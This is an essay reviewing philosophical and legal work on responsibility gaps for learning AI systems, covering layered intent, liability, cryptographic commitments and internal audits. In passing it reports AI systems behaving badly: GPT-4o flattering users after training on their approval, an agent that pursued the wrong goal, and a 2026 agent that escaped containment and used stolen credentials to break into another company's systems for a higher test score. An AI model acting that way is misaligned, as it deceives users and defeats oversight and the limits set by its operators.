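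In one of his examples, a Mars rover films the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses both to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. In another example, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves battery power, starts to gallop, and runs into a child.

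Matthias's lift example is less convincing. The lifts in an office tower learn the building's traffic to minimise overall waiting time. They leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias concludes that the manufacturer is not responsible, because it could not have predicted or prevented this. Suppose, though, that 600 people use the lifts in that half-hour, and that fetching the executive promptly would delay each of the other 599 by four seconds. Together they would lose about 40 minutes, whereas he loses 30. By the measure the manufacturer chose, leaving him there is the better result. Nobody could have predicted who would be stranded or on which day, but anyone who thought about the objective could have seen that it let a few people wait a very long time, and could have added a maximum wait.

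Another of Matthias's cases is a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it lean towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. Matthias says that the programmer is not to blame for a false alarm because he did the best he could. That seems right, but it justifies how the programmer used his control over the errors and does not show that he had no control.

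The main question is how much a maker must know to be responsible. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because even if 97 percent of lifts run within one percent of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors. But people seldom require certainty before they blame someone. A driver who speeds past a school every morning cannot know which child will run out, or when, and is still responsible for hitting one. *Find the Gap* points out that people routinely have gaps in knowledge and control, and hold each other responsible anyway. In another footnote, Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He treats this as a different point, yet failure to warn was one of the claims that Meta lost in K.G.M. v. Meta.

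His argument does work for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Cursor had a fair excuse when it discarded Composer's failed examples and the model learned to make broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The next company that does this will have a weaker excuse, because it will have had reason to expect the result.

### Layered intent

Hilbert builds his argument from the way engineers make learning systems:

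1. Every machine-learning system pursues an objective that a human specified before learning began.
2. Training, deployment, use and later oversight add further deliberate choices by identifiable people.
3. An output therefore combines the intentions of all these people, even if none of them chose that output.
4. Each person's responsibility rises with how specifically they intended the output and how foreseeable the harm was.
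5. So an inquiry into a harmful output can trace the people whose choices shaped it and divide responsibility among them.

Premise 1 applies even to "unsupervised" learning, where nobody labels the data but a researcher still chooses the objective. Hilbert sorts such choices into five layers. The table's last column applies these layers to the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

| Layer | Who acts | What they decide | In the GPT-4o update |
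|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors, developers | What the system optimises | To reward users' approval alongside other qualities |
| 1. Training | Developers | Data, architecture, feedback | To train on thumbs-up ratings and fresher data |
| 2. Deployment | Providers, deployers | Audience, instructions, safeguards | To launch despite some testers' unease |
| 3. Use | Users | Prompts and instructions | To ask about, say, leaving a job |
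| 4. Duty of care | Users, operators | How to watch for harm and correct it | To restore the old version |

Hilbert uses dice to explain how responsibility comes in degrees. Someone who makes a die that can land only one way knows and intends the result, while someone who makes a fair die chooses the odds but not any particular roll. If rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage, the fair die's maker didn't intend it, but could calculate how often to expect it and print a warning, which might shift responsibility to the person who rolls. Hilbert suggests that a language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, whose odds the developer shaped through training.

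Hilbert puts the chance of a streak at 0.01 percent. That is roughly right for one particular number, such as five sixes, but in his example any number will do, so the chance is six times higher:

$$6 \times \left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{1296} \approx 0.077\%$$

If a million people each roll five times, about 770 of them will cause damage. A maker who sells on that scale can be almost certain of harming someone without knowing whom. Matthias dismissed this kind of knowledge.

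Hilbert reaches a finding by asking three questions at each layer. The first, attribution, is whether the choice was this party's own conduct, and under what description they intended it. OpenAI's staff intentionally rewarded answers that users liked, which turned out to mean rewarding flattery too, though they did not intend that. The second, causation, is whether the choice led to the harm, whether harm of that kind was foreseeable, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it. This question is awkward for OpenAI, which had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no release test for it. The third, apportionment, is how large each party's share is. Where nobody can separate the contributions, the law can make every party liable for the whole sum, and the victim may collect it from any of them.

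Hilbert has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, and he thanks a lawyer who represents thousands of people suing social media companies. His argument that somebody always owes something is convenient for plaintiffs, which is a reason to check it carefully but not to reject it.

### Four gaps in the law

Hilbert denies that there is a gap in responsibility, but he finds four gaps in how it is enforced. One is that when several companies supply the data, the base model, the later training and the product, a victim will struggle to prove each one's share. He suggests borrowing from the US law on contaminated sites, under which each polluter is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. A second is that opacity makes it hard for a victim to prove that a particular design choice caused an output. He favours having courts presume a defect when a system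 causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care. A third is that lawsuits take years, so he wants an agency with the power to authorise the riskiest systems before they are sold.

Hilbert's remaining gap, behaviour after deployment, matters most for systems that keep learning, but he gives it only one short paragraph. Product liability traditionally depends on whether a product was defective when it left the manufacturer. Hilbert considers a customer who removes the safety guardrails from a developer's model, and says the developer's share of the liability should fall and the customer's should rise. That is sensible, but in his example a person made the change, and there may be no such person when a system changes by learning in service.

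His own analogy shows the difficulty. Suppose that the die shifts its balance slightly after every roll, and that after a year one face comes up half the time while each of the other five comes up a tenth of the time. The chance of five identical rolls is now

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5 + 5 \times \left(\frac{1}{10}\right)^5 \approx 3.1\%$$

The warning was accurate when the maker printed it, but it now understates the danger by a factor of 40, even though nobody tampered with the die. The duty to notice the change belongs to layer 4, where Hilbert's table lists end users, consumers and operators but not developers. A player who owns one die is unlikely to detect the shift, whereas a manufacturer that collects results from thousands of them could. Elsewhere Hilbert writes of a company's continuing obligation to monitor its product, and accountability for a system that learns in use should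 rest mainly on that obligation.

### Whether the chain of intent can break

According to Hilbert, the chain of intent would break only if a system replaced its objective with one that did not derive from any human input. He says no existing system can do this, and he considers such machines a matter for science fiction and metaphysics.

Defined this way, the chain is almost impossible to break. Even a system that rewrote its whole objective would be using a procedure that somebody built, and with enough effort a lawyer could find human input there. But if every machine passes the test, the test cannot help separate harms for which someone is to blame from harms for which nobody is.

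A system can also depart from its designers' intentions without rewriting anything. In the coin experiment, the agent learned to run to a place while the specified objective still rewarded reaching the coin. Hilbert correctly counts such failures as downstream consequences of human choices. He also makes the stronger claim that unexpected behaviour in pursuit of a goal deepens the responsibility of whoever set the goal. His example is an incident in July 2026, in which an operator disabled an AI agent's safety classifiers and told it to score well on a cybersecurity test. Over four and a half days and some 17,600 recorded actions, the agent escaped its containment and used stolen credentials to enter another company's systems in search of a higher score. The claim is persuasive in that case, because the break-in was a means to the goal and the operator had removed the safeguards. It does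 not apply to the coin agent, which pursued something nobody had asked for.

Tracing a harm to someone's decision is not enough to blame them for it. A teacher who taught a burglar to read building plans helped cause the burglary, but is not to blame for that reason alone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, set a more demanding condition, which they also call tracing. At least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system must know enough about its capabilities and limits, be aware that they may have to answer for its behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role. On this view, a manager can be blamed for putting a car on the road while knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. The two philosophers are less sure about blaming developers, who have less power over such decisions. They also doubt that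 some learning systems able to reprogram themselves can remain under meaningful human control. On their account, responsibility can fail long before a system has no human input at all.

Hilbert does not treat causation as sufficient for responsibility either. Attribution comes first, and a remote or innocent contribution receives a small share of responsibility or none. This answers the objection about the burglar's teacher. But it also means that an unbroken causal chain establishes very little about responsibility, which depends almost entirely on how an inquiry weighs each link.

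### Rewards from other models and from users

Developers now often train one model on another model's ratings of its answers. Hilbert replies that this adds a step between people and the trained model but doesn't disconnect them, because people gave the rating model its objective. That seems correct, though incomplete. A manager who delegates hiring to an assistant is still responsible for choosing and supervising the assistant.

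The trouble comes from premise 4. Each additional model makes the developer's intent less specific about any given answer, so a developer could reduce its responsibility by putting more models between itself and the product. Hilbert surely doesn't want that result. To avoid it, he has to rely on the developer's duty to check the rating model and on what a check would have revealed, neither of which depends on how specific anyone's intention was.

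Rewards from users fit Hilbert's layers badly. He places users at layer 3, where they write prompts, and makes them answerable for misuse. But when a company trains on their ratings, they also contribute to layer 1. Someone who gave GPT-4o a thumbs-up in spring 2025 meant, at most, "I like this answer". They did not know how much that click would count in training, and could not have foreseen the effect of millions of similar clicks. OpenAI chose to collect the ratings and decided how much they counted, so by Hilbert's own scale almost all of the responsibility belongs to the company. A group of users who deliberately fed a model bad ratings could bear more responsibility, since Hilbert already accepts that it can shift towards people who trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, though the company keeps a share if the safeguards were inadequate.

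### Intent or foreseeability

Hilbert ends his article with the sentence "Responsibility flows where intention goes," but his own rules suggest otherwise. He grades blame by what each party "knew or should have known", and he says people can be liable for an output they didn't specifically intend if their intentional decisions made that category of harm a foreseeable risk.

He appeals to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they take to their ends. Her principle supports only part of his argument. He discusses a chatbot that formed an intimate bond with a teenager who later died by suicide. If the company used intimacy to keep people talking, then it intended the intimacy. But the boy's death did not serve that purpose, so it was not an intended means. Blaming the company for the death also requires claiming that it should have foreseen the danger of offering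 such a product to vulnerable young people.

Facebook's case helps separate intention from knowledge as grounds for responsibility. Suppose Mark Zuckerberg wanted exactly the same thing from "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018 and in April 2020. By April 2020 his staff had told him what effects the ranking was having, and most people would blame him more for keeping it then than for using it in 2018. Since his intention is the same on both dates, the extra blame must come from his knowledge.

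Intent still matters because the law punishes deliberate harm more severely than carelessness. Investigators can also use the record of deliberate choices to identify people to question. For most harms from learning systems, though, the case against those people will rest on what they could foresee and what they had a duty to do about it.

On this reading, Hilbert and Matthias disagree less than they seem to. Both have grounds to excuse a maker who could not have foreseen even the kind of harm that occurred. They differ over how often makers are in that position, which is partly an empirical question, and Hilbert has the better evidence. A meta-analysis he led of 151 algorithm audits found that about 8 to 10 percent of recommendations were potentially harmful, with similar rates across platforms. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis or mania in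 a given week, which Hilbert converts to 630,000 people. Having published that estimate, OpenAI cannot call a conversation with a delusional user unforeseeable, although the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill.

Makers also have more control over the odds than Matthias supposed. Hilbert reports that on a child-safety benchmark for emotional grooming and manipulation, GPT-4o scored 8 percent, GPT-5.2 scored 90 and the later GPT-5.4 fell to 77. He infers that such scores reflect business choices, although the fall might equally have been an accident. Either way, OpenAI could have measured it before release.

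### Other answers to the responsibility gap

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argues against the view that machines act on their own. He observes that anyone who chooses to use a dangerous device that works at random is responsible for the damage, so unpredictability alone does not remove responsibility. A responsibility gap could arise only if the machine were acting as a largely independent agent. Nyholm thinks automated cars and most military robots are better understood as junior partners that pursue goals set by people and work under human supervision.

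He contrasts two crashes from 2016. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, Google accepted "some responsibility" and promised to improve the software. When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck, killing the Tesla's driver, the company insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible", but it also promised better sensors. A company that can respond to a crash by improving how its cars behave has a kind of control over them that the customer lacks. An operator that sends out a new recommender model every ten minutes has the same kind of control, since it could also stop sending them out.

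de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replied that gaps remain when many people are involved but are not obviously working together. This is a serious problem for Nyholm. A company that supplies a base model may never have heard of the firm that retrains it on customer complaints, and it is a stretch to call them collaborators.

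Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* sets out his reasoning as a dilemma. If an inquiry can trace responsibility to a human, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If it cannot, and machines are not fit to be blamed, then the demand to blame somebody was mistaken, so again there is no gap. The second half of this argument is rather hasty, because even if nobody deserves blame, the injured person still has medical bills and no explanation. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also reject the gap. They argue that some harms are blameless and that blame for the rest falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators, depending on whether those people built the machine to pose a morally acceptable risk.

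That amounts to a duty attached to a role, and it fills much of the responsibility gap without any special theory of machines. A lift manufacturer ought to test for very long waits whether or not it can predict a particular one. People can also take on responsibility that nobody could have forced on them. Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, suggests that people often have good reasons to do so even when they would otherwise be free of blame. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose sharing this task in medicine. The weakness is that companies tend to volunteer when the damage is small, as Google did when its car had hurt nobody.

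Strict liability makes a party pay for harm without proof of fault, whether or not that party has volunteered to take responsibility. EU product law does this for defective goods, and Hilbert compares it to the rule for people who keep wild animals. The victim gets compensation even if every premise in Matthias's argument is true. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that such rules are useful but think they are not enough, because risky conduct that hurts nobody goes unpunished and a rich company may simply pay. Matthias now seems to share the second worry. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that society will have to confront the largest technology firms, and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule", if it wants to close the responsibility gap.

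Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the 2004 article described only one of four gaps, the gap in culpability, or deserved blame. A second gap arises when a doctor cannot explain to a patient why a machine gave a diagnosis, and a third when a public agency cannot explain a decision to citizens because a contractor's software made it. The fourth is that engineers and managers may not realise that preventing future harm is part of their job. Compensation does not close any of the last three gaps. They are also unconvinced by the comparison with bridges, which sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. They reply that engineers broadly agree on what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, while whether anyone can set such standards for AI is the point in dispute.

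### An auditor with only the designers' statements

Suppose the stranded executive complains, and an auditor receives one document from the lift manufacturer. In it, the manufacturer honestly states, "The system learns each building's traffic in order to keep waiting times low."

An auditor who accepted Matthias's argument could do little with the designers' statement. It describes what they wanted before the lifts began to learn, and its mention of learning supports their excuse. The auditor would at least ask for the operating manual, to see whether it warned the building's owner about long waits.

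An auditor using Hilbert's layers would request much more information, because the statement covers only part of layer 0. It does not specify whether the objective was to reduce the average wait or the longest one, and the complaint may depend on that. The auditor would also need the building manager's chosen settings and any earlier complaints from the 34th floor, since these help show what the parties could foresee. For Nyholm, the key fact would be who could stop or retrain the lifts on the day.

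Tigard draws on the philosopher David Shoemaker's idea that people answer for a decision by giving their "instead of" reasons, which explain why they did one thing rather than another. Statements of purpose rarely contain such reasons. If the manufacturer had considered a ten-minute limit on waiting and rejected it to improve the average, a memo recording that choice would be more useful to the auditor than sincere statements of purpose. Anna Stepanov's memo at Facebook was a record of this kind.

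A designer's honesty about her intentions may even be part of the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a technology manager who is convinced that her products benefit the public and that limiting their bad effects is not her responsibility. If an auditor asked about her intentions, she would give a truthful and reassuring answer. The auditor could discover what was wrong only by asking what she had checked.

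Under Hilbert's rebuttable presumption, the missing records would hurt the manufacturer instead of the executive. If a court accepted long waits as a foreseeable kind of harm, the company would have to prove it had taken adequate care, and a sentence about keeping waiting times low would not prove that.

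## Proving that the announced rule was applied: the Accountable Algorithms proposal

An auditor cannot tell from the lift manufacturer's sentence about waiting times which rule the lifts were following when they stranded the executive. An organisation can be honest about its purpose and still run a different program from the one it describes, or change the program for one customer. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a US law journal article by seven computer scientists and lawyers, proposes a way to rule this out. Early on, they ask, "how do you judge the intent of a piece of software?" Courts developed their methods for human officials, whom they can question about their reasons, but a program has no reasons to give. The proposal therefore largely sets intent aside and requires an organisation to settle on a rule, then prove that it applied that rule to everyone.

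### Why publishing the code does not settle the matter

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code, the instructions that programmers write, is neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability, although it is a common demand. Experts overlook faults even in code that anyone may read. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, remained in public code for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding that class of error missed it. Some programs also behave differently depending on the time of day or the installed version of other software. Testing shows only how a program behaves in the cases tried. H. G. Rice also proved in 1953 that, for any non-trivial property of what programs do, no automatic method can tell correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

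Even people who understand a program's code cannot tell from it whether an organisation used the program. A traveller pulled aside at an airport could read the selection program and still wonder whether an official had picked her on a whim. Logs are weak evidence because whoever controls the computer can usually rewrite them. With machine learning, the code shows how the system learns but not the rule it has learned from the data.

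Publication can also do harm, since tax cheats would adapt to a published list of warning signs, and applicants for a loan or a visa don't want strangers reading their files. The article argues that publication is unnecessary because an organisation can prove facts about a program while keeping the program secret.

A maker's assurance does not prove that a system applied the announced rule. "Accountable Algorithms" gives the example of a medical radiation machine that was approved based on its manufacturer's claims, all of which the manufacturer may well have believed. A subtle bug let the machine give unsafe doses, causing six accidents and three deaths.

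### Procedural regularity and the four tools

Procedural regularity means that an organisation decided every case by the same rule, which it recorded before it knew whose cases would come up. Each decision must be reproducible from the rule and the facts of the case, and if chance plays a part, no interested party may control it. The idea comes from due process in US constitutional law, which forbids rules made for one individual. A check for procedural regularity would expose an official who quietly added points for people with a certain postcode, sex and month of birth, which together can identify a single person, but as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, it would not expose an agency that applied a foolish or cruel rule to everybody.

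The Accountable Algorithms proposal relies on four tools. One of them, software verification, proves by logic that a program has some property whatever data it receives, for example that it never crashes. Aircraft makers use it. The proof shows that the program matches its specification, a precise statement of what it should do, but the specification may be unlawful or unwise.

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The agency takes a file m, such as its program, chooses a long random number r as the opening key, and computes a short code:

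$$c = \text{Com}(m, r)$$

The agency then publishes c, perhaps in a newspaper or an official gazette to establish the date. Nobody can work out m from c, a property called hiding. The agency also can't find a different file and key that give the same c, a property called binding. If a court later orders the agency to hand over m and r, the court repeats the calculation and checks whether the result is c. The agency could still commit to a meaningless file or falsely claim to have lost the key, but a court can then presume that the missing information would have hurt the agency's case, as it may when a party destroys evidence.

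A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. A sales contractor could use one to show a client that she had paid enough tax without disclosing her prices. Kroll and colleagues propose that an agency publish three commitments: A to its rule, B to the facts of a case, and C to the outcome. The agency then proves that the rule in A, applied to the facts in B, gives the outcome in C. If A is the same in every case, the agency applied the same rule to everyone. The method also works for other properties that a computer can check, such as whether an applicant's credit score would have been the same if her gender had been different.

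Random choices need a separate safeguard because any result that a lottery could produce looks legitimate. A dishonest operator can run the program millions of times and keep the result it likes. An employee of an association that runs US state lotteries was sentenced to ten years for rigging a draw through software he had installed. To prevent rigging, the program should compute all its random choices by a fixed formula from one recorded number, the seed, so that anyone who has the seed can replay the draw. The seed should combine numbers from several sources, including one that the operator committed to beforehand and one from an outsider, so that no single party can control it.

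### The visa lottery

The article's main example is the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department offers 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. The department groups applicants into six regions and puts each group in random order. It selects winners from the top of each list, using a formula based on recent immigration to decide how many, and officials then screen them. Some applicants suspect that the department favours its friends. Winners can face reprisals at home from people who believe the visa was a reward for secret collaboration. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management led the department to announce incorrect results.

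Publishing everything would not help. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would produce different winners. Applicants also don't want the public to know that they applied. The department could publish anonymous record numbers instead of names, but it could then assign a winning number to a favoured person after the draw.

Kroll and colleagues suggest that the department publish a commitment to its program long before the draw, and another to all the applications. The seed could come from a public ceremony, from independent organisations, or from PINs that applicants choose themselves. After the draw, the department would publish a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, run on the committed applications, gave the announced result. An oversight body would check separately that the program does what the statute requires. It is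 harder to stop the department from adding invented applicants and giving their places to whomever it likes. The article cites research on secure voting for ways to prevent this.

The lottery suits this method unusually well. Congress wrote the rule, so nobody needs to ask what the programmers wanted, and the rule stays the same throughout a draw.

### A chain of rule versions

A rule that changes is harder to certify, but Kroll and colleagues allow for a separate commitment to each version of a policy. The following invented example builds on that.

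A city agency pays small claims for storm damage. It has too few inspectors to visit everyone, so it sends one only when a claim exceeds a threshold, which it keeps secret so that people won't claim just below it. The threshold starts at $500. Every month the agency updates it from what the inspectors found. If a is the average size of the inspected claims that proved sound, and b the average of those that proved faulty, then

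$$T_{\text{new}} = \frac{a + b}{2}$$

In a month when the inspectors find no sound claims or no faulty ones, the threshold stays put. This is a very simple form of machine learning, because the agency chooses the procedure and the data determine the rule. The agency proceeds as follows:

1. Before the first month, it publishes one commitment to version 0 of the rule, with its threshold of $500, and another to the update procedure.
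2. Claims arrive for $300, $450, $600 and $900. For each, the agency publishes commitments to the amount and to the decision, and a proof that version 0 gives that decision for that amount. Each claimant receives the opening keys to her own case.
3. Inspectors visit the last two claimants. They find the $600 claim sound and the $900 claim faulty, and the agency commits to these findings.
4. The new threshold is (600 + 900) / 2 = $750. The agency commits to this version 1 before it sees any claims from the second month. It also proves that the committed procedure, applied to version 0 and the committed findings, produces version 1.
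5. In the second month, every decision comes with a proof that refers to version 1.

| | What anyone can check | What stays hidden unless a court orders disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The agency fixed each version before that month's claims | The threshold |
| Decisions | Each one followed from the version in force | Other people's claims and outcomes |
| Findings | The agency did not alter them after committing to them | What the inspectors found |
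| Update | The procedure fixed at the start produced version 1 | The procedure itself |

The proofs don't rule out mistakes by the inspectors or claims invented by the agency. The threshold also isn't perfectly secret. If the claimants for $450 and $600 compare their outcomes, they learn that it lies between those amounts, however good the cryptography is.

Suppose the director decides in the third month to set the threshold by hand because the inspectors are overworked. The agency can commit to the new version, but it can't prove that the old procedure produced it. The missing proof shows when the director intervened and gives an overseer a specific decision to ask about. Outsiders learned only from leaked documents how Facebook had changed the weight of its "angry" reaction. A published chain would have shown at the time that the formula had changed, though the weights would have stayed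 secret until someone with authority demanded them.

### What the chain leaves out

In the second month, claims arrive for $400, $700, $800 and $1,000. The agency inspects the last two and finds the $800 claim sound and the $1,000 claim faulty, so the threshold rises to $900, halfway between them. The threshold can never fall, because inspectors see only claims above it, and the midpoint between the average sound claim and the average faulty claim they see must also be above it. Each month the agency inspects fewer people, and anyone who pads a $700 claim escapes inspection. This happens even though every proof is valid and the agency sincerely wants to catch faulty claims.

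The fault is a feedback loop like the one in Kuaishou's advertising system, because the update procedure learns only from claims the rule has already selected. Kroll and colleagues discuss a hiring system that has wrongly learned to rate women as weak candidates. They recommend that it sometimes choose at random against its own prediction and record the outcomes. The city agency could likewise inspect a few small claims every month and use a public seed to prove that it picked them fairly. But someone would first have to notice the fault, because the proofs do not reveal it.

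A larger model can go wrong in the same way, and its rule is much harder to read than a threshold. In his 2020 chapter, Kroll describes researchers who trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it rated patients with asthma as safer than others. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospital automatically sent these patients to intensive care, where the extra attention kept more of them alive. A proof of training would have correctly confirmed that the researchers ran the stated procedure on the stated data. The agent that learned to run to the coin's old position would also have passed. Such proofs can show that a model was trained on the specified objective and data, but not that the objective was a good one or that the model learned to pursue it.

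Kroll and colleagues concede that nobody can verify a learned decision rule in the way they propose for ordinary programs, because the designer of a learning system doesn't set the rule directly. They suggest instead that policymakers name properties the learned rule must have. A public program then checks the secret rule for those properties, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the rule passed.

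Choosing the right property to prove is difficult. "Accountable Algorithms" gives the example of a social network that tries to detect fake profiles by looking for unusual names. Most of its users come from cultures with a small stock of common names, so a name that nobody else has is suspicious. Some Native American cultures value unique names, and the network would flag many of their members as fake. The network could prove that its program does not use ethnicity, yet the program would be fairer if it did. Computer scientists have formal definitions of fairness that can be enforced during training, including the rule that similar people should have similar chances of each outcome. Someone still has to define "similar", and the article leaves that choice to policymakers and later review by courts.

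"Accountable Algorithms" discusses changing rules only briefly. It notes that some systems update after every query, so any published description is immediately out of date, and an investigator would need to know exactly when and how the system interacted with its surroundings. It maintains that certification can still work without a fixed rule, but the methods it describes constrain what a model learns in training and do not track the model through thousands of updates. The article also understates one use of commitments for changing software. Many US jurisdictions require certification of voting machines, but according to a footnote, officials have often run newer, uncertified versions because they wanted a repair or an added feature. A commitment to each version would expose the substitution.

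Procedural regularity also means less than it appears to when a system keeps learning after deployment. A recommender that loads a new model every ten minutes may treat two identical people differently if one arrives at noon and the other at a quarter past. The company fixed in advance only how the rule changes. That is still worth proving, since it rules out meddling in individual cases, but it gives a user little idea of how the system will treat her.

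### What the proofs cost

Commitments take little computation, and a company could easily publish 144 of them a day. Proofs can take more. Kroll and colleagues warn in a footnote that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and that anyone drafting a requirement should take this into account.

Cryptographers have since built proof systems for neural networks. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, which proves that a hidden model was trained correctly on hidden data. For an image classifier with ten million parameters, each training step took about 15 minutes to prove, and checking the proof took a fraction of a second. At that speed, a run of 10,000 steps would take more than a hundred days to prove. The same year Haochen Sun and colleagues published zkLLM, which proves that a language model computed its output correctly. For a model with 13 billion parameters,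 producing a proof took just under 15 minutes. Proving times have probably fallen since, but at these speeds a company would hesitate to prove every answer it gives to millions of users.

In a less demanding arrangement, the company would seal a record of each version of the model, its training data and its settings, and an inspector would open and repeat only a few updates, picked at random. A company that could not predict which updates would be picked would have good reason to follow the announced rule in every update. However, the inspector would see the company's secrets, and the company would have to store data that it might prefer to delete.

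### Purpose and records in Kroll's later work

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, disputed the idea that some software is beyond understanding. People build or operate software for a purpose, and whoever decides that it is good enough for that purpose must have reasons, even if nobody can follow the program's inner workings. An advertising company may be unable to tell a user why she saw a particular advertisement, but it knows why it pays for the system and measures whether the system is worth the expense. When outsiders find such a system opaque, Kroll blames the power of those who run it more than the technology.

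Kroll would therefore have investigators ask how an organisation arrived at its requirements, who set them, which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. Responsible organisations leave traces of these decisions in design documents and tests. These questions bring the designers' intentions back into the inquiry as Shoemaker's "instead of" reasons. They also put Kroll at odds with Matthias. Kroll rejects the view that a system's effects are unforeseeable accidents. He compares its makers to doctors, who can't predict every outcome but still have to meet a standard of care.

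The argument is strongest at release, before updates make the judgement of the system's fitness outdated. To address this, Kroll proposes continuing to measure what the system does.

One of his own examples shows why knowing the design is not enough. US courts making bail decisions use a program called COMPAS, which estimates how likely an arrested person is to be arrested again. Its designers required a given score to mean the same risk for everyone, which sounds fair. The program wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people, and this came to light only because an outside news organisation, ProPublica, counted the errors. The disparity followed mathematically from the design requirement, given the difference in arrest rates.

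Kroll's 2020 chapter calls for records that describe what the system actually did, stay unaltered until somebody reviews them, and are visibly trustworthy to everyone who relies on the review. Commitments serve the second and third aims well, but Kroll adds that records achieve little if people ignore them. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), he argues more broadly that an organisation should be able to show how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, so that an investigator could reconstruct which settings and decisions lay behind a model's behaviour at a given moment.

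*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) observes that a record can connect a change to the test that preceded it even if nobody judged whether the test justified the change. The storm-damage agency is in this position. It has a perfect link from version 0 to version 1 but no reason to think version 1 is better. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites evidence on how record-keeping changes organisations. Most people who noticed a change thought it was for the better, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing of entries, put events in flattering categories or falsified records. A commitment prevents anyone from altering an entry later, but it doesn't ensure that the entry was true when it was made.

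### The institution around the algorithm

Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, thinks much of this literature starts in the wrong place. A program can't hold obligations, answer questions or suffer consequences, so "attention to algorithms alone is a false path". She treats accountability as a social practice among people and organisations, which needs shared norms to become established.

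Like Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Johnson finds that AI lacks the standards that bridge builders have. When a beam fails, investigators can judge its manufacturer, the engineers and the builders by the norms of their trades. Designers of algorithms have few such norms for choosing data, setting weights or deciding when a model is accurate enough.

Johnson lists the 2017 article "Accountable Algorithms" among works that treat transparency as the solution. This is a little unfair, because the article spends many pages on the limits of transparency and assumes throughout that courts or other overseers will use the evidence. It also warns lawmakers that if they leave a statute vague, an unelected programmer will fill in the details, and suggests that they consider requiring a statement of purpose for each algorithm. Kroll's later emphasis on power and neglected records is even closer to Johnson's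 position.

Her objection explains why the tools fit some cases much better than others. The visa lottery has a statute that serves as the norm, and courts and an inspector general can act on a failed proof. In 2018 no public body was entitled to demand Facebook's ranking weights, and there was no agreed standard for how much an angry reaction should count. Even if Facebook had proved that it applied the same formula to every user, nobody would have had the authority to tell it to change the formula.

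## Internal audits, model documents and records of a changing objective

Facebook's employees could look up the ranking weights that outsiders could not demand to see, and its data scientists traced many of the ranking's bad effects. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out a method for making such checks routine. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The team wanted companies to examine a system before launch, because outside audits tend to come after it has hurt people. They warn that the work is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

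### The internal audit

The audit has five stages, each of which produces its own documents.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the system's purpose and whom it could affect | Product requirements, the company's declared principles, ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Interview the people building it and start listing ways it could fail | Map of who did what, interview findings |
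| Artifact collection | Gather existing records and ask for missing ones | Checklist, model cards, datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rank the risks by likelihood and severity | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and plan repairs with the engineers | Repair plan, design history file, summary report |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The auditors notice that the booth could exclude some autistic people, and people from cultures where people don't smile for formal photographs. They find that 77.8 percent of the faces in the training data are of people aged 45 or under. In tests, the detector works worse for some groups, so the engineers plan to retrain it on more varied faces and to keep the feature off unless a customer switches it on.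 In a second invented case, a tool that screens families for child abuse, the same process might end with the company cancelling the project.

This method captures intent better than a mission statement. The product requirements record what the client wants, and the interviews are meant to uncover the value judgements behind the numbers, such as how many false accusations are acceptable for the screening tool to miss fewer abused children. Auditors also use the interviews to look for decisions that are sensible individually but harmful in combination, as OpenAI's were in the GPT-4o update.

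The auditors judge all this against the company's own declared principles. For the imaginary firm that builds the photo booth, these are transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics find such principles vague, but use them because no formal, universal standard exists. They also don't set a pass mark. If the smile detector works less well for older customers, the auditors must decide how large a difference counts as unfair and defend that figure to colleagues who want to launch.

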